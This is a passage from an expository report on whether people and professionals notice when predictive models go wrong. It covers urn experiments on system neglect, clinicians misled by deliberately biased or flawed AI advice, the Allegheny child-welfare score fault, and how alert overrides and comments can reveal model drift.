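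### Deciding in advance when to use a model

Before they see individual cases, people could also decide where a model is worth using. Lai and colleagues asked 240 crowdworkers to do this for a model that detects toxic comments. They searched real comments, looked at how the model handled them, and wrote down keywords. The model could then act only on comments that contained a keyword. Some participants worked with a model trained on comments from the same community, and others with one trained on different data.

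Both models had a higher PPV with these rules than without them. With the familiar model, the combination also did better than flagging every comment that contained a keyword. The participants could find cases on which the shifted model was more reliable, but they would have done at least as well using the keywords alone.

Lai and colleagues also mention an informal test on Reddit, in which a version of their model reported comments to a community's moderators. The moderators asked them to shut it down because too many of the reports were wrong. Moderators can check a report by reading the comment, whereas a nurse with two alerts a week has to wait for an outcome.

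A rule about how much to trust people and how much to trust AI may itself fail on new cases. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tests formulas that combine human and AI forecasts with fixed weights. The researchers fitted each formula on all topics but one, then applied it to the remaining topic. Some formulas carried over well, and on questions about closing prices, the formula fitted to other topics was even more accurate than one fitted to those questions, perhaps because it was fitted to more data. On other topics the formulas carried over less well, sometimes where the relation between the human and AI forecasts had changed a lot. The researchers conclude that such changes are hard to anticipate. A bank that had learned how much weight to give its analysts on mortgages could not assume the same weight would suit business loans.

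### Noticing that an urn has changed

These experiments all tested how people treat particular cases or groups of cases. The urn experiment by Wang and colleagues instead directly tested whether people notice that the world has changed. Participants judged from a series of coloured balls whether the urn had changed, a task that Massey and Wu first gave to 40 participants in *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005). The screen always showed participants everything they needed to calculate the right answer.

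Bayes' rule gives the correct estimate after one blue ball. The likelihood ratio is the share of blue balls in the blue urn divided by their share in the red urn. The table shows the calculation for two of the settings Wang and colleagues used. The last row comes from the weights that best described their volunteers' estimates.

| After one blue ball | Stable setting, noisy signal | Unstable setting, clear signal |
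|---|---|---|
| Chance of a switch before the ball | 1% | 10% |
| Odds of a switch before the ball | 1 to 99 (0.0101) | 1 to 9 (0.111) |
| Blue balls in the red and blue urns | 40% and 60% | 10% and 90% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 9 |
| Odds of a switch after the ball | 0.0152 | 1 |
| Correct probability of a switch | 1.5% | 50% |
| Probability implied by volunteers' estimates | 7% | 20% |

The correct answers differ by a factor of more than 30, but the volunteers' answers differ by less than a factor of three. On average, they treated a 1% chance of a switch as if it were 3.7%, and a 10% chance as if it were 6.5%. Massey and Wu call this "system neglect". People react mainly to the signal in front of them and too little to the system that produced it, meaning how often things change and how reliable the signals are. This would explain why the volunteers overreacted in the first setting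 and underreacted in the second.

System neglect is a difference in how people react across settings, so it can occur even if they don't overreact in any of them. In Massey and Wu's first study, participants changed their estimates too little in 11 of the 12 settings. They underreacted most in the setting that was least stable and had the clearest signals. Despite feedback after every round, the pattern persisted through all 18 rounds, with some improvement early on.

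In another of their studies, 50 participants predicted the colour of the next ball instead of estimating a probability. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the most stable and noisiest setting, they started when the true chance of a switch averaged only 11%. In the least stable and clearest setting, they waited until it was 90%. Overall, they predicted 64% of the balls correctly, compared with 69% for someone who followed Bayes' rule.

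Random mistakes could produce a similar pattern, since a person who should answer 100% can only err by answering too low. Massey and Wu checked this by giving 32 students series of balls whose correct final answer was always between about 40% and 60%, so that students could err in either direction. The students still gave too much weight to the balls and too little to the setting.

In comments that the journal eLife published with the study by Wang and colleagues, the reviewers accepted the pattern but questioned its explanation. People are notoriously bad at reasoning with numerical probabilities, so the way the experimenters presented the information may partly explain the results. Some participants may have ignored the numbers. Others may have drawn every figure towards the average for the experiment, or avoided reporting confident answers such as 5% or 95%. Wang and colleagues replied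 that their earlier work had found system neglect without numerical probabilities. Reluctance to report extreme numbers also cannot easily explain the study in which people only named a colour. The tendency to draw figures towards an average is harder to rule out.

These explanations have different remedies, but each implies that people distinguish too little between settings. A hospital that has just replaced a laboratory test resembles the unstable setting. The urn experiments suggest that staff who know about the new test may underuse that knowledge and change their minds too slowly when clear errors appear.

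The comparison has limits because nurses do not see the probability of drift on a screen. Hospital staff also sometimes react immediately to clear signals, as they did to the faulty reminders in Boston.

### Naming what has changed

In the urn experiments, people were told what kind of change to look for. In *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people, recruited through university mailing lists, to work out for themselves how two large sets of face photographs differed. The difference was that part of the new set contained faces with particular features, such as hats or glasses. Software ranked the new images by how unusual they were and displayed them beside similar images from the original set. Participants spent 10 to 20 minutes on each of two comparisons and could name up to five differences in each.

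| What had changed | Participants who found it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Hats | 58 |
| Smiles | 33 |
| Glasses | 26 |
| Beards and moustaches | 15 |
| Neckties | 9 |

Almost everyone found the hats, but few found the neckties, though both are plainly visible once pointed out. The participants also had advantages over a radiologist on an ordinary day, since they knew that something had changed, had software to direct their attention, and had no other work to do.

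Participants' accuracy depended considerably on the software. One version measured similarity with a network trained to tell the two sets of images apart, and showed one unusual image at a time beside its closest matches. Of the differences in glasses, smiles and neckties that people named using this version, 85% were real. With the three other versions, 35% to 48% were real, and people named an average of 1.4 to 1.8 differences that did not exist. A committee that received such reports from its staff would have to investigate more false leads than real changes.

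## Do professionals recognise a model that has gone wrong?

Most participants in these experiments were laypeople. Doctors know far more about the cases they judge, so they might recognise a wrong prediction that a layperson would accept. Several research teams have tested this by giving clinicians faulty model output.

### A pneumonia model that detected age

For a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed the first two cases without AI and the next six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three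 from one the researchers had deliberately biased.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a prediction. The standard model's heatmaps highlighted relevant areas of the lungs, while the biased model's highlighted signs of age such as low bone density.

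Without AI, the clinicians' judgments were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the predictions changed this.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Each clinician made nine judgments with a biased model, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per person. The Hospitalist reports that the loss was mainly in specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. The loss was about four times as large as the gain from the standard model. At these rates, if a model without heatmaps was biased for one patient in five, the loss in diagnostic accuracy for that patient would about cancel the gain for the other four.

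The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team meant the faults to be obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model. A pneumonia prediction based on bone density is plainly faulty, but clinicians could see this only if they understood the heatmap.

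### How similar is a biased model to a shifted one?

Both kinds of model make systematic mistakes that look plausible individually. Suppose a hospital trains a model in years when nearly all its respiratory failure patients over 80 have pneumonia. The model learns to rely on age and is usually right. If heart failure later becomes the main cause in that age group, the model will make the same mistakes as Jabbour's, though many of its predictions will still be correct.

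However, Jabbour's model was an extreme case because it had learned nothing about pneumonia except its supposed link to age. Most of the models tested during the pandemic lost only a little of their ability to rank patients. Their extra mistakes would be harder to spot, but relying on them would also do less harm.

Under a real shift, professionals' main advantage is that they may know about the change, such as a new laboratory test or a new disease. The experiment also removed this advantage, because nothing in the hospital had changed. However, participants' medical knowledge was still valid. A new disease can make doctors' experience out of date along with the model, as the new troponin tests did, and doctors might then do worse than Jabbour's participants.

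### Wrong readings of mammograms and brain scans

Experience protects radiologists to some extent from following a model's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, much like a model that deteriorates suddenly after a period of good performance.

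| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced group was more than twice as likely as the inexperienced group to rate a mammogram correctly, but still got more than half of them wrong. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the 11 members of the inexperienced group had a mean of five months' experience with mammograms.

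The table probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it compares them with correct suggestions rather than with unaided reading. Some of the difference must come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the radiologists were responding to a simulated product.

Very experienced readers seemed unaffected by false AI marks in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. The number of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 19 of 30 to 7 with the false marks. It fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. But there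 were only three readers at each level, so this is weak evidence that experts are unaffected.

Professionals may also be vulnerable to bad advice whatever its source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who labelled some of the advice as coming from an AI although humans had written all of it. Inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

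### Flawed advice from language models

Training in the weaknesses of AI did not prevent automation bias in a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. In one group, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

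The physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the three correct recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole difference came from the other three cases, where it would have been about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

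In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each unaided, then showed them a language model's answers with citations and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The benefit depended on the model's accuracy. Of the questions that three physicians rated, the model answered about 88% correctly. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer 64% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer 35% of the time. If these rates stayed the same after a shift, and the model's mistakes were unrelated to the physicians', a fall in the model's accuracy to 57% would roughly cancel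 the benefit. Out of 100 questions, the physicians would start with 71 right and 29 wrong. They would then correct about 29 × 0.57 × 0.64 = 11 answers and spoil about 71 × 0.43 × 0.35 = 11. Below that accuracy, they would do better without the model unless they noticed the decline and relied on it less.

Citations seem to make wrong answers more persuasive. Physicians who were initially right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who found an answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously. Still, the result suggests a particular danger when medical knowledge changes, because a language model could cite a genuine guideline that experts have since replaced, and a physician who checked it would find that it supported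 the outdated answer.

### Do explanations help?

Heatmaps have had little effect on accuracy elsewhere too. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. It rose to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

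Written reasoning looks more promising at first. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues say this is because the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the model was right.

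The figures for wrong diagnoses only partly support this explanation. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time after reading its reasoning, and 63% to 80% of the time after reading a list. But those who saw only a diagnosis did so 25% to 31% of the time, so reasoning did not clearly protect them better than no explanation. It may have helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses. GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, getting 80% of cases right instead of 75%, so the 30% figure is based on only four wrong diagnoses.

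*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and additional step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

### Intensive care doctors who resisted bad advice

In some experiments, professionals were much better at recognising bad advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a patient chart and a researcher who played the nurse. The physicians chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw an AI's recommendation. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations from being carried out automatically, compared with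 29% of the safe ones. Senior physicians were slightly more likely than junior ones to stop unsafe advice, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, which are easier to recognise than a somewhat inflated risk score. The researchers had also told participants that nobody had tested the AI prospectively, which may have made them more cautious.

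Stopping 29% of safe recommendations could cause problems in practice. In the experiment, one in three recommendations was unsafe, and about 59% of the physicians' stops were justified. If only one in 100 were unsafe and physicians behaved the same way, about one stop in 36 would be justified.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used a real model with a weakness that was not visible in its average performance. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations appeared better overall than the doctors' original decisions, but it did significantly worse in some kinds of complex case. The researchers then gave complex cases to 228 US critical care physicians, after a panel of five experts had decided which treatments were best for each patient.

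Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the best options 56.3% of the time. Always following the recommendation would have lowered that to 31.8%. Physicians without AI chose one of the best options 47.1% of the time, and the difference from 56.3% was not statistically significant. The trial therefore does not establish that the weak advice helped or harmed their choices.

The physicians chose the exact treatment the model recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without AI. The increase was not significantly different for good and poor advice, so they were not simply recognising bad recommendations and rejecting them. With poor advice, however, they often chose a neighbouring option, such as the recommended amount of fluid with a different decision about blood pressure drugs. These options were much more likely to be among the best than treatments further from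 the recommendation. A few participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient.

### A faulty score at a child-welfare hotline

The strongest evidence for human judgment comes from a real fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, the workers also saw a risk score from 1 to 20, produced by models that used county records to predict whether a child would be removed from home or reported again.

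A technical fault caused some database queries to return zero when the true value was not zero. This was a distribution shift because a zero in the training data meant that a person had no such history, but once the model was in use, a zero could also mean that the query had failed. Most of the displayed scores were still close to the correct ones, but some were far too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done up to December 2017.

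Workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave a case with the highest-risk label uninvestigated, yet they sent only 66% of these cases for investigation, and 57% of those that had received the label by mistake. They corrected scores that were too low more often than scores that were too high. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of the underestimated cases for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. These decisions seem to have been good, because after investigation the agency accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

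The workers had information that the model lacked. They heard what the caller said, and they could look up a family's history in the county's data system, which still held the correct values. The model used only the inputs that the queries returned, including the false zeros. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed.

Workers agreed less often with wrong scores, but this does not prove that they recognised the scores as wrong. The pattern would be the same if they had ignored the score and relied on the call and the records. They did not ignore it entirely, because among cases that correctly qualified for the highest-risk label, they sent 71% for investigation after the tool arrived, up from 58% before. They seem to have used the score as one source among several, which limited the damage when it was wrong.

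Workers corrected individual cases without identifying the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected it if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score. A worker who knew that a parent had a long history with the agency could then have seen that the tool showed a zero instead. The same display might instead have persuaded workers to stop checking the original records.

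### When professionals do better

Independent information helped the call workers, but it is not always enough. Jabbour's participants had symptoms and laboratory results as well as the X-ray, yet many still followed the biased model. Without AI, they were wrong about a quarter of the time, so the other evidence often left room for doubt. Festor's physicians could reject an extreme dose with much more confidence. A radiologist who sees only the mammogram that the AI has read has no independent information.

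Forming a view before seeing the model's output may also help. Festor's physicians did this and resisted most of the unsafe advice. Chanda's physicians did too, but still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the order. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis both as a first opinion and as a second one, but the order that works best with a good model may not be the safest with a bad one. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions had little benefit when they arrived after physicians had formed a hypothesis, so forming a view first may also make good advice less useful.

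Clinicians who judge a case before seeing a model's prediction can still become less independent of the model over time. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong's team believed the clinicians had unconsciously adopted the model's criteria. If those criteria later became outdated, the clinicians might make the same mistakes as the model even when they judged the case first.

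Feedback would help them notice such mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same error. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had only six cases and little chance to learn which kinds of advice to distrust.

### What short experiments leave out

Mistakes in these experiments harmed nobody, so participants may have taken less care than they would with real patients. The physicians in Sivaraman's study took a median of 106 seconds per case. In practice, clinicians can often order another test, ask a colleague or wait to see how a patient responds. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that common measures such as trust and reliance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians.

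Faulty advice was also unusually common. It made up 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram experiment and half of the AI predictions in Jabbour's. Clinicians who use a model for months might become familiar with its output and better at catching its errors. They might also stop checking if the model is nearly always right, and then miss the errors that follow a shift.

The experiments with planted errors test whether professionals can correct single outputs. Their main limitation is that they are too short to show whether professionals would notice drift. In the earlier example, a nurse needed about 60 alerts with known outcomes to detect that a model's PPV had halved, whereas Jabbour's participants each saw three biased predictions.

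## What do ignored alerts do to human oversight?

Those experiments asked participants to consider a model's advice. On the wards, advice often arrives as an alert in the middle of other work. Staff override most alerts, closing them without following the recommendation. People who receive many alerts, most of them unhelpful, pay less attention to them over time, which is called alert fatigue. Staff who dismiss alerts without thinking cannot correct a model's mistakes, and others can no longer use their responses to tell whether the model has drifted.

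### How often clinicians override alerts

Most of the research concerns drug alerts, which warn a prescriber about an allergy, an unusual dose or two drugs that interact. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than statistical models, but the same clinicians see both kinds on the same screens. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, with average override rates from 46% to 96%.

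For drug-interaction alerts alone, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and estimated an override rate of 90%. The newest review, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), covers 44 studies and puts the rate at 79.8%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%, so neither average reliably predicts the rate at a particular hospital.

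Reviewers disagree much more about how many overrides are appropriate. They usually read the patient's record and compare the prescriber's reason with written criteria. In the studies that Poly and colleagues tabulate, reviewers judged 83% to 100% of allergy alert overrides appropriate, but 0% to 84% of drug interaction overrides. The 0% and an 82% result both come from studies of intensive care units that overlapped for several months in 2016, so differences in the criteria or the choice of alerts probably explain much of the gap. Some overrides harm patients. Five of the 23 studies looked at adverse drug events, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more of them.

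### When most overrides are correct

A high override rate can be desirable when most alerts are false. If a sepsis model has a positive predictive value of 26%, a nurse who dismisses every false alert and no correct one overrides 74% of alerts. Version 2 of the Epic model produced 21 to 35 alerts per imminent case of sepsis. At that rate, nurses who responded perfectly would override 95% to 97% of alerts, about as many as nurses who had stopped reading them.

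*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. Nearly half of the alerts concerned a single combination of two blood thinners. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of those. At these rates, 1,000 alerts would lead to 882 overrides, and if the reviewed overrides were typical, pharmacists would recommend changing about 28. Prescribers accepted 79% of the pharmacists' recommendations, so they would later agree that about 22 of the 882 overrides were wrong.

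### Why people stop responding

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Clinicians might have too much work to separate useful alerts from useless ones, or they might become desensitised to alerts they see repeatedly. The researchers analysed 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and 2013.

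Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder lowered the likelihood of acceptance by 30%, for example from 20% to 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that a clinician had already seen for the same patient that year was five percentage points higher. But clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept reminders, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

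These results favour the overload explanation, although Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The results also come from comparing different clinicians, who may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. If more alerts cause less attention, a shift that makes a model send more alerts would make staff less likely to act on each one, including the correct ones.

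Removing alerts has had only modest success in restoring attention. In January 2014, a Baltimore hospital stopped showing drug-interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after the change, counting only orders that triggered a single alert.

| Type of alert | Alerts before | Accepted before | Alerts after | Accepted after |
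|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
| Allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |

The acceptance rate for drug-interaction alerts nearly doubled, but this does not show that prescribers paid more attention. They accepted 398 of these alerts before the change and 175 after it. If they had always accepted about 175 severe alerts in five months, the other 223 acceptances would have come from about 14,800 intermediate alerts, a rate of 1.5%. Removing those intermediate alerts would then have raised the average without changing anyone's behaviour. Prescribers also did not respond more often to the other types of alert.

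A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units had a better result. The units switched, in random order, to a system that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a group of intensive care doctors and pharmacists had judged only 62% of the potential alerts clinically relevant. After the switch, patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 doses (statistically adjusted). However, four of the units had no drug-interaction alerts beforehand, so the trial added alerts there instead of removing them.

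### Alerts that still help

Alerts can be useful even when people dismiss many of them. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies with 19,580 patients. In the 18 studies that reported deaths, the risk of dying was 19% lower with an alert system (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). If 15 of 100 patients would die without alerts, about 12 would die with them. Patients also received antibiotics and fluids sooner. The reduction in deaths was 22% for electronic alerts and 14% for other methods, such as announcements to staff, though the 14% figure is compatible with no effect.

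Only one of the 22 studies was a randomised trial, with 598 patients. Many of the others compared patients from before and after a hospital introduced alerts, and sepsis care may have improved for other reasons. Still, the evidence suggests that switching alerts off because staff override most of them could lead to more deaths. Alerts can only benefit patients if staff act on enough of the correct ones, which may be a small share of all alerts.

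### What overrides reveal about drift

Overrides could also give early warning of drift, because a computer records them immediately, before anyone knows the outcomes. But the warning depends on how staff choose which alerts to dismiss.

Let *a* be the share of correct alerts that staff dismiss and *b* the share of false ones. The override rate is then *a* × PPV + *b* × (1 − PPV). If PPV falls from 0.26 to 0.13, the override rate rises by (*b* − *a*) × 0.13. The table shows three examples, and its last column uses the formula and standards from the earlier calculation of how many alerts a nurse would need to see.

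| How staff respond | Override rate at a PPV of 26% | Override rate at a PPV of 13% | Alerts needed to detect the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss every false alert and no correct one | 74% | 87% | About 60 |
| Dismiss 98% of false alerts and 85% of correct ones | 94.6% | 96.3% | About 1,000 |
| Dismiss 95% of alerts, whether or not they are correct | 95% | 95% | No number is enough |

A hospital with 60 alerts a day, and staff who perfectly distinguish correct alerts from incorrect ones, could detect the fall in a day without outcome data. In the second example, detection would take more than two weeks, and small changes in staffing or software could easily raise the override rate by the same 1.7 points. In the third, the override rate does not change even though the model's alerts have become half as likely to be right.

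Even attentive staff may not override enough false alerts to reveal a failing model, because they have to recognise the alerts as false at the time, and some shifts make this harder. Early in the pandemic, a nurse might reasonably have accepted a sepsis alert for a feverish patient who turned out to have Covid-19. The clinicians who followed Jabbour's biased pneumonia model would likewise have overridden it too rarely to expose it.

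Override logs also contain nothing about patients the model misses, because nobody can dismiss an alert that never appeared. Wright and colleagues studied faulty reminders and concluded that missing alerts are particularly difficult to detect. If a shift made a sepsis model miss more cases but left its PPV unchanged, the override rate would stay the same.

A lack of complaints about alerts does not show that staff are using them. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, describes staff who felt less fatigue from alerts of little use because they did not rely on them.

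Alert fatigue is also hard to tell apart from drift. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and only three reported how many overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the share of alerts that staff respond to appropriately, after allowing for other influences.

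Drift can also distort this measure. Staff who dismiss 95% of alerts, whether correct or not, respond appropriately to 95% of false alerts and 5% of correct ones. At a PPV of 26%, they respond appropriately to 0.74 × 0.95 + 0.26 × 0.05 = 72% of all alerts. If the PPV falls to 13%, the figure rises to 83%. The increase comes entirely from the model getting worse, though it could look as if staff had become more careful. A hospital can avoid this mistake by measuring responses to correct and false alerts separately, but it needs outcome data to tell them apart.

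### Hospitals that examined their override logs

Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, used overrides to screen about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic in the first half of 2023. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The researchers plotted the number of overrides over time and found that three of these alerts had risen sharply while the other eight were stable. The override rate would not have distinguished the two groups, since it averaged 95.3% for the rising alerts and 95.0% for the stable ones.

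One of the three alerts warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match an infection. It began firing much more often in April 2023, around the time the clinic ended universal masking for Covid-19. A technical group found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. The log showed the surge, but explaining it took interviews with staff, which pointed to the new masking policy. The interviews also revealed that bedside nurses at the worst affected site, many of them new, thought the alert was outside their job. A panel of more than 30 experts had not been familiar with the alert.

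Written comments on overridden alerts can reveal more than override counts. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* reports that Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital group now called Mass General Brigham, discovered this by chance when a student researcher reading override comments noticed signs of broken alerts. A systematic search followed, and the article reports that the comments exposed malfunctions in 26% of all active rules.

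Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt University Medical Center now have staff who read users' comments on alerts every working day. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) reports 623,270 comments between January 2019 and June 2022. One alert warned anaesthetists that a heart surgery patient had not received a beta blocker, and a user commented that the patient had already received one. The team found that the alert's list of beta blockers lacked carvedilol, a common one. Adding it cut the number of these alerts by 97%.

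Comments on a set of sepsis alerts were harder to interpret. Staff constantly complained that they did not understand why the alerts appeared and that their patients did not have sepsis. The team decided the main problem was a lack of explanation and rewrote the alerts to show the relevant risk factors, vital signs and test results. Clinicians seemed to prefer the new version, but the number of alerts did not fall. If the patients really did not have sepsis, adding explanations did not prevent the false alerts.

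Users left a comment on only 1.8% of alerts at Mass General Brigham and 0.9% at Vanderbilt. At those rates, a nurse with two alerts a week would write one or two comments a year. A single comment can be enough to expose a missing drug, but comments would rarely expose a fall in PPV. A working model also sends false alerts, so a comment that a patient does not have sepsis doesn't show that the model has gotten worse.

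### Why recorded reasons mislead

Many hospitals also ask prescribers to choose a reason for overriding an alert from a menu. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) collected these reasons from 10 US sites, where prescribers overrode 91% of 3.1 million alerts in 2016. Some menus offered three options and one offered 100. Two sites required a reason, while at the other eight, prescribers gave one for 8% to 82% of overrides.

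Many of the recorded reasons cannot be accurate. Seven sites offered options unrelated to drug interactions, such as a statement that the patient was not pregnant, and prescribers chose these options about 85,000 times. Wright and colleagues suggest that people faced with a long list may pick the top item or a random one to get on with the order. Prescribers answered "will monitor" or something similar about 40% of the time, but they usually had to order the monitoring separately, and the log does not record whether they did.

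The menus also blur distinctions that would help to detect drift. Because sites worded their options so differently, the researchers grouped "inaccurate warning", which suggests that the system is wrong, with "this is not clinically significant", which suggests that it is right about something unimportant. Only two sites let prescribers report an error in the data, and that option accounted for 2,841 of the two million recorded reasons.

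A hospital could offer a more useful choice, such as "this patient does not have the predicted condition", and compare the answers with later outcomes. In 2022, neither Mass General Brigham nor Vanderbilt had an equivalent way to collect feedback on predictive models, so Rubins and colleagues left those models out of their study.

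## How did human judgment over financial models fare in crises?

Banks and funds calculate their trading profits and losses every day, so in a market crisis everyone there can quickly see heavy losses and notice that a model may be wrong. They may still not know whether the model's estimates are too high or too low, by how much, or for how long. Without knowing this, a fund manager whose model has just lost a lot of money cannot tell whether to sell or wait.

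### Funds that sold before the rebound

Quantitative hedge funds use models to choose hundreds of stocks to buy and hundreds to bet against. Market-neutral funds keep the two sides equal, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect them. In the second week of August 2007, many of these funds suffered record losses, although the US stock market rose on the first two days of heavy losses. The press reported that some funds that had been among the most consistently profitable had lost 5% to 30% so far that month.

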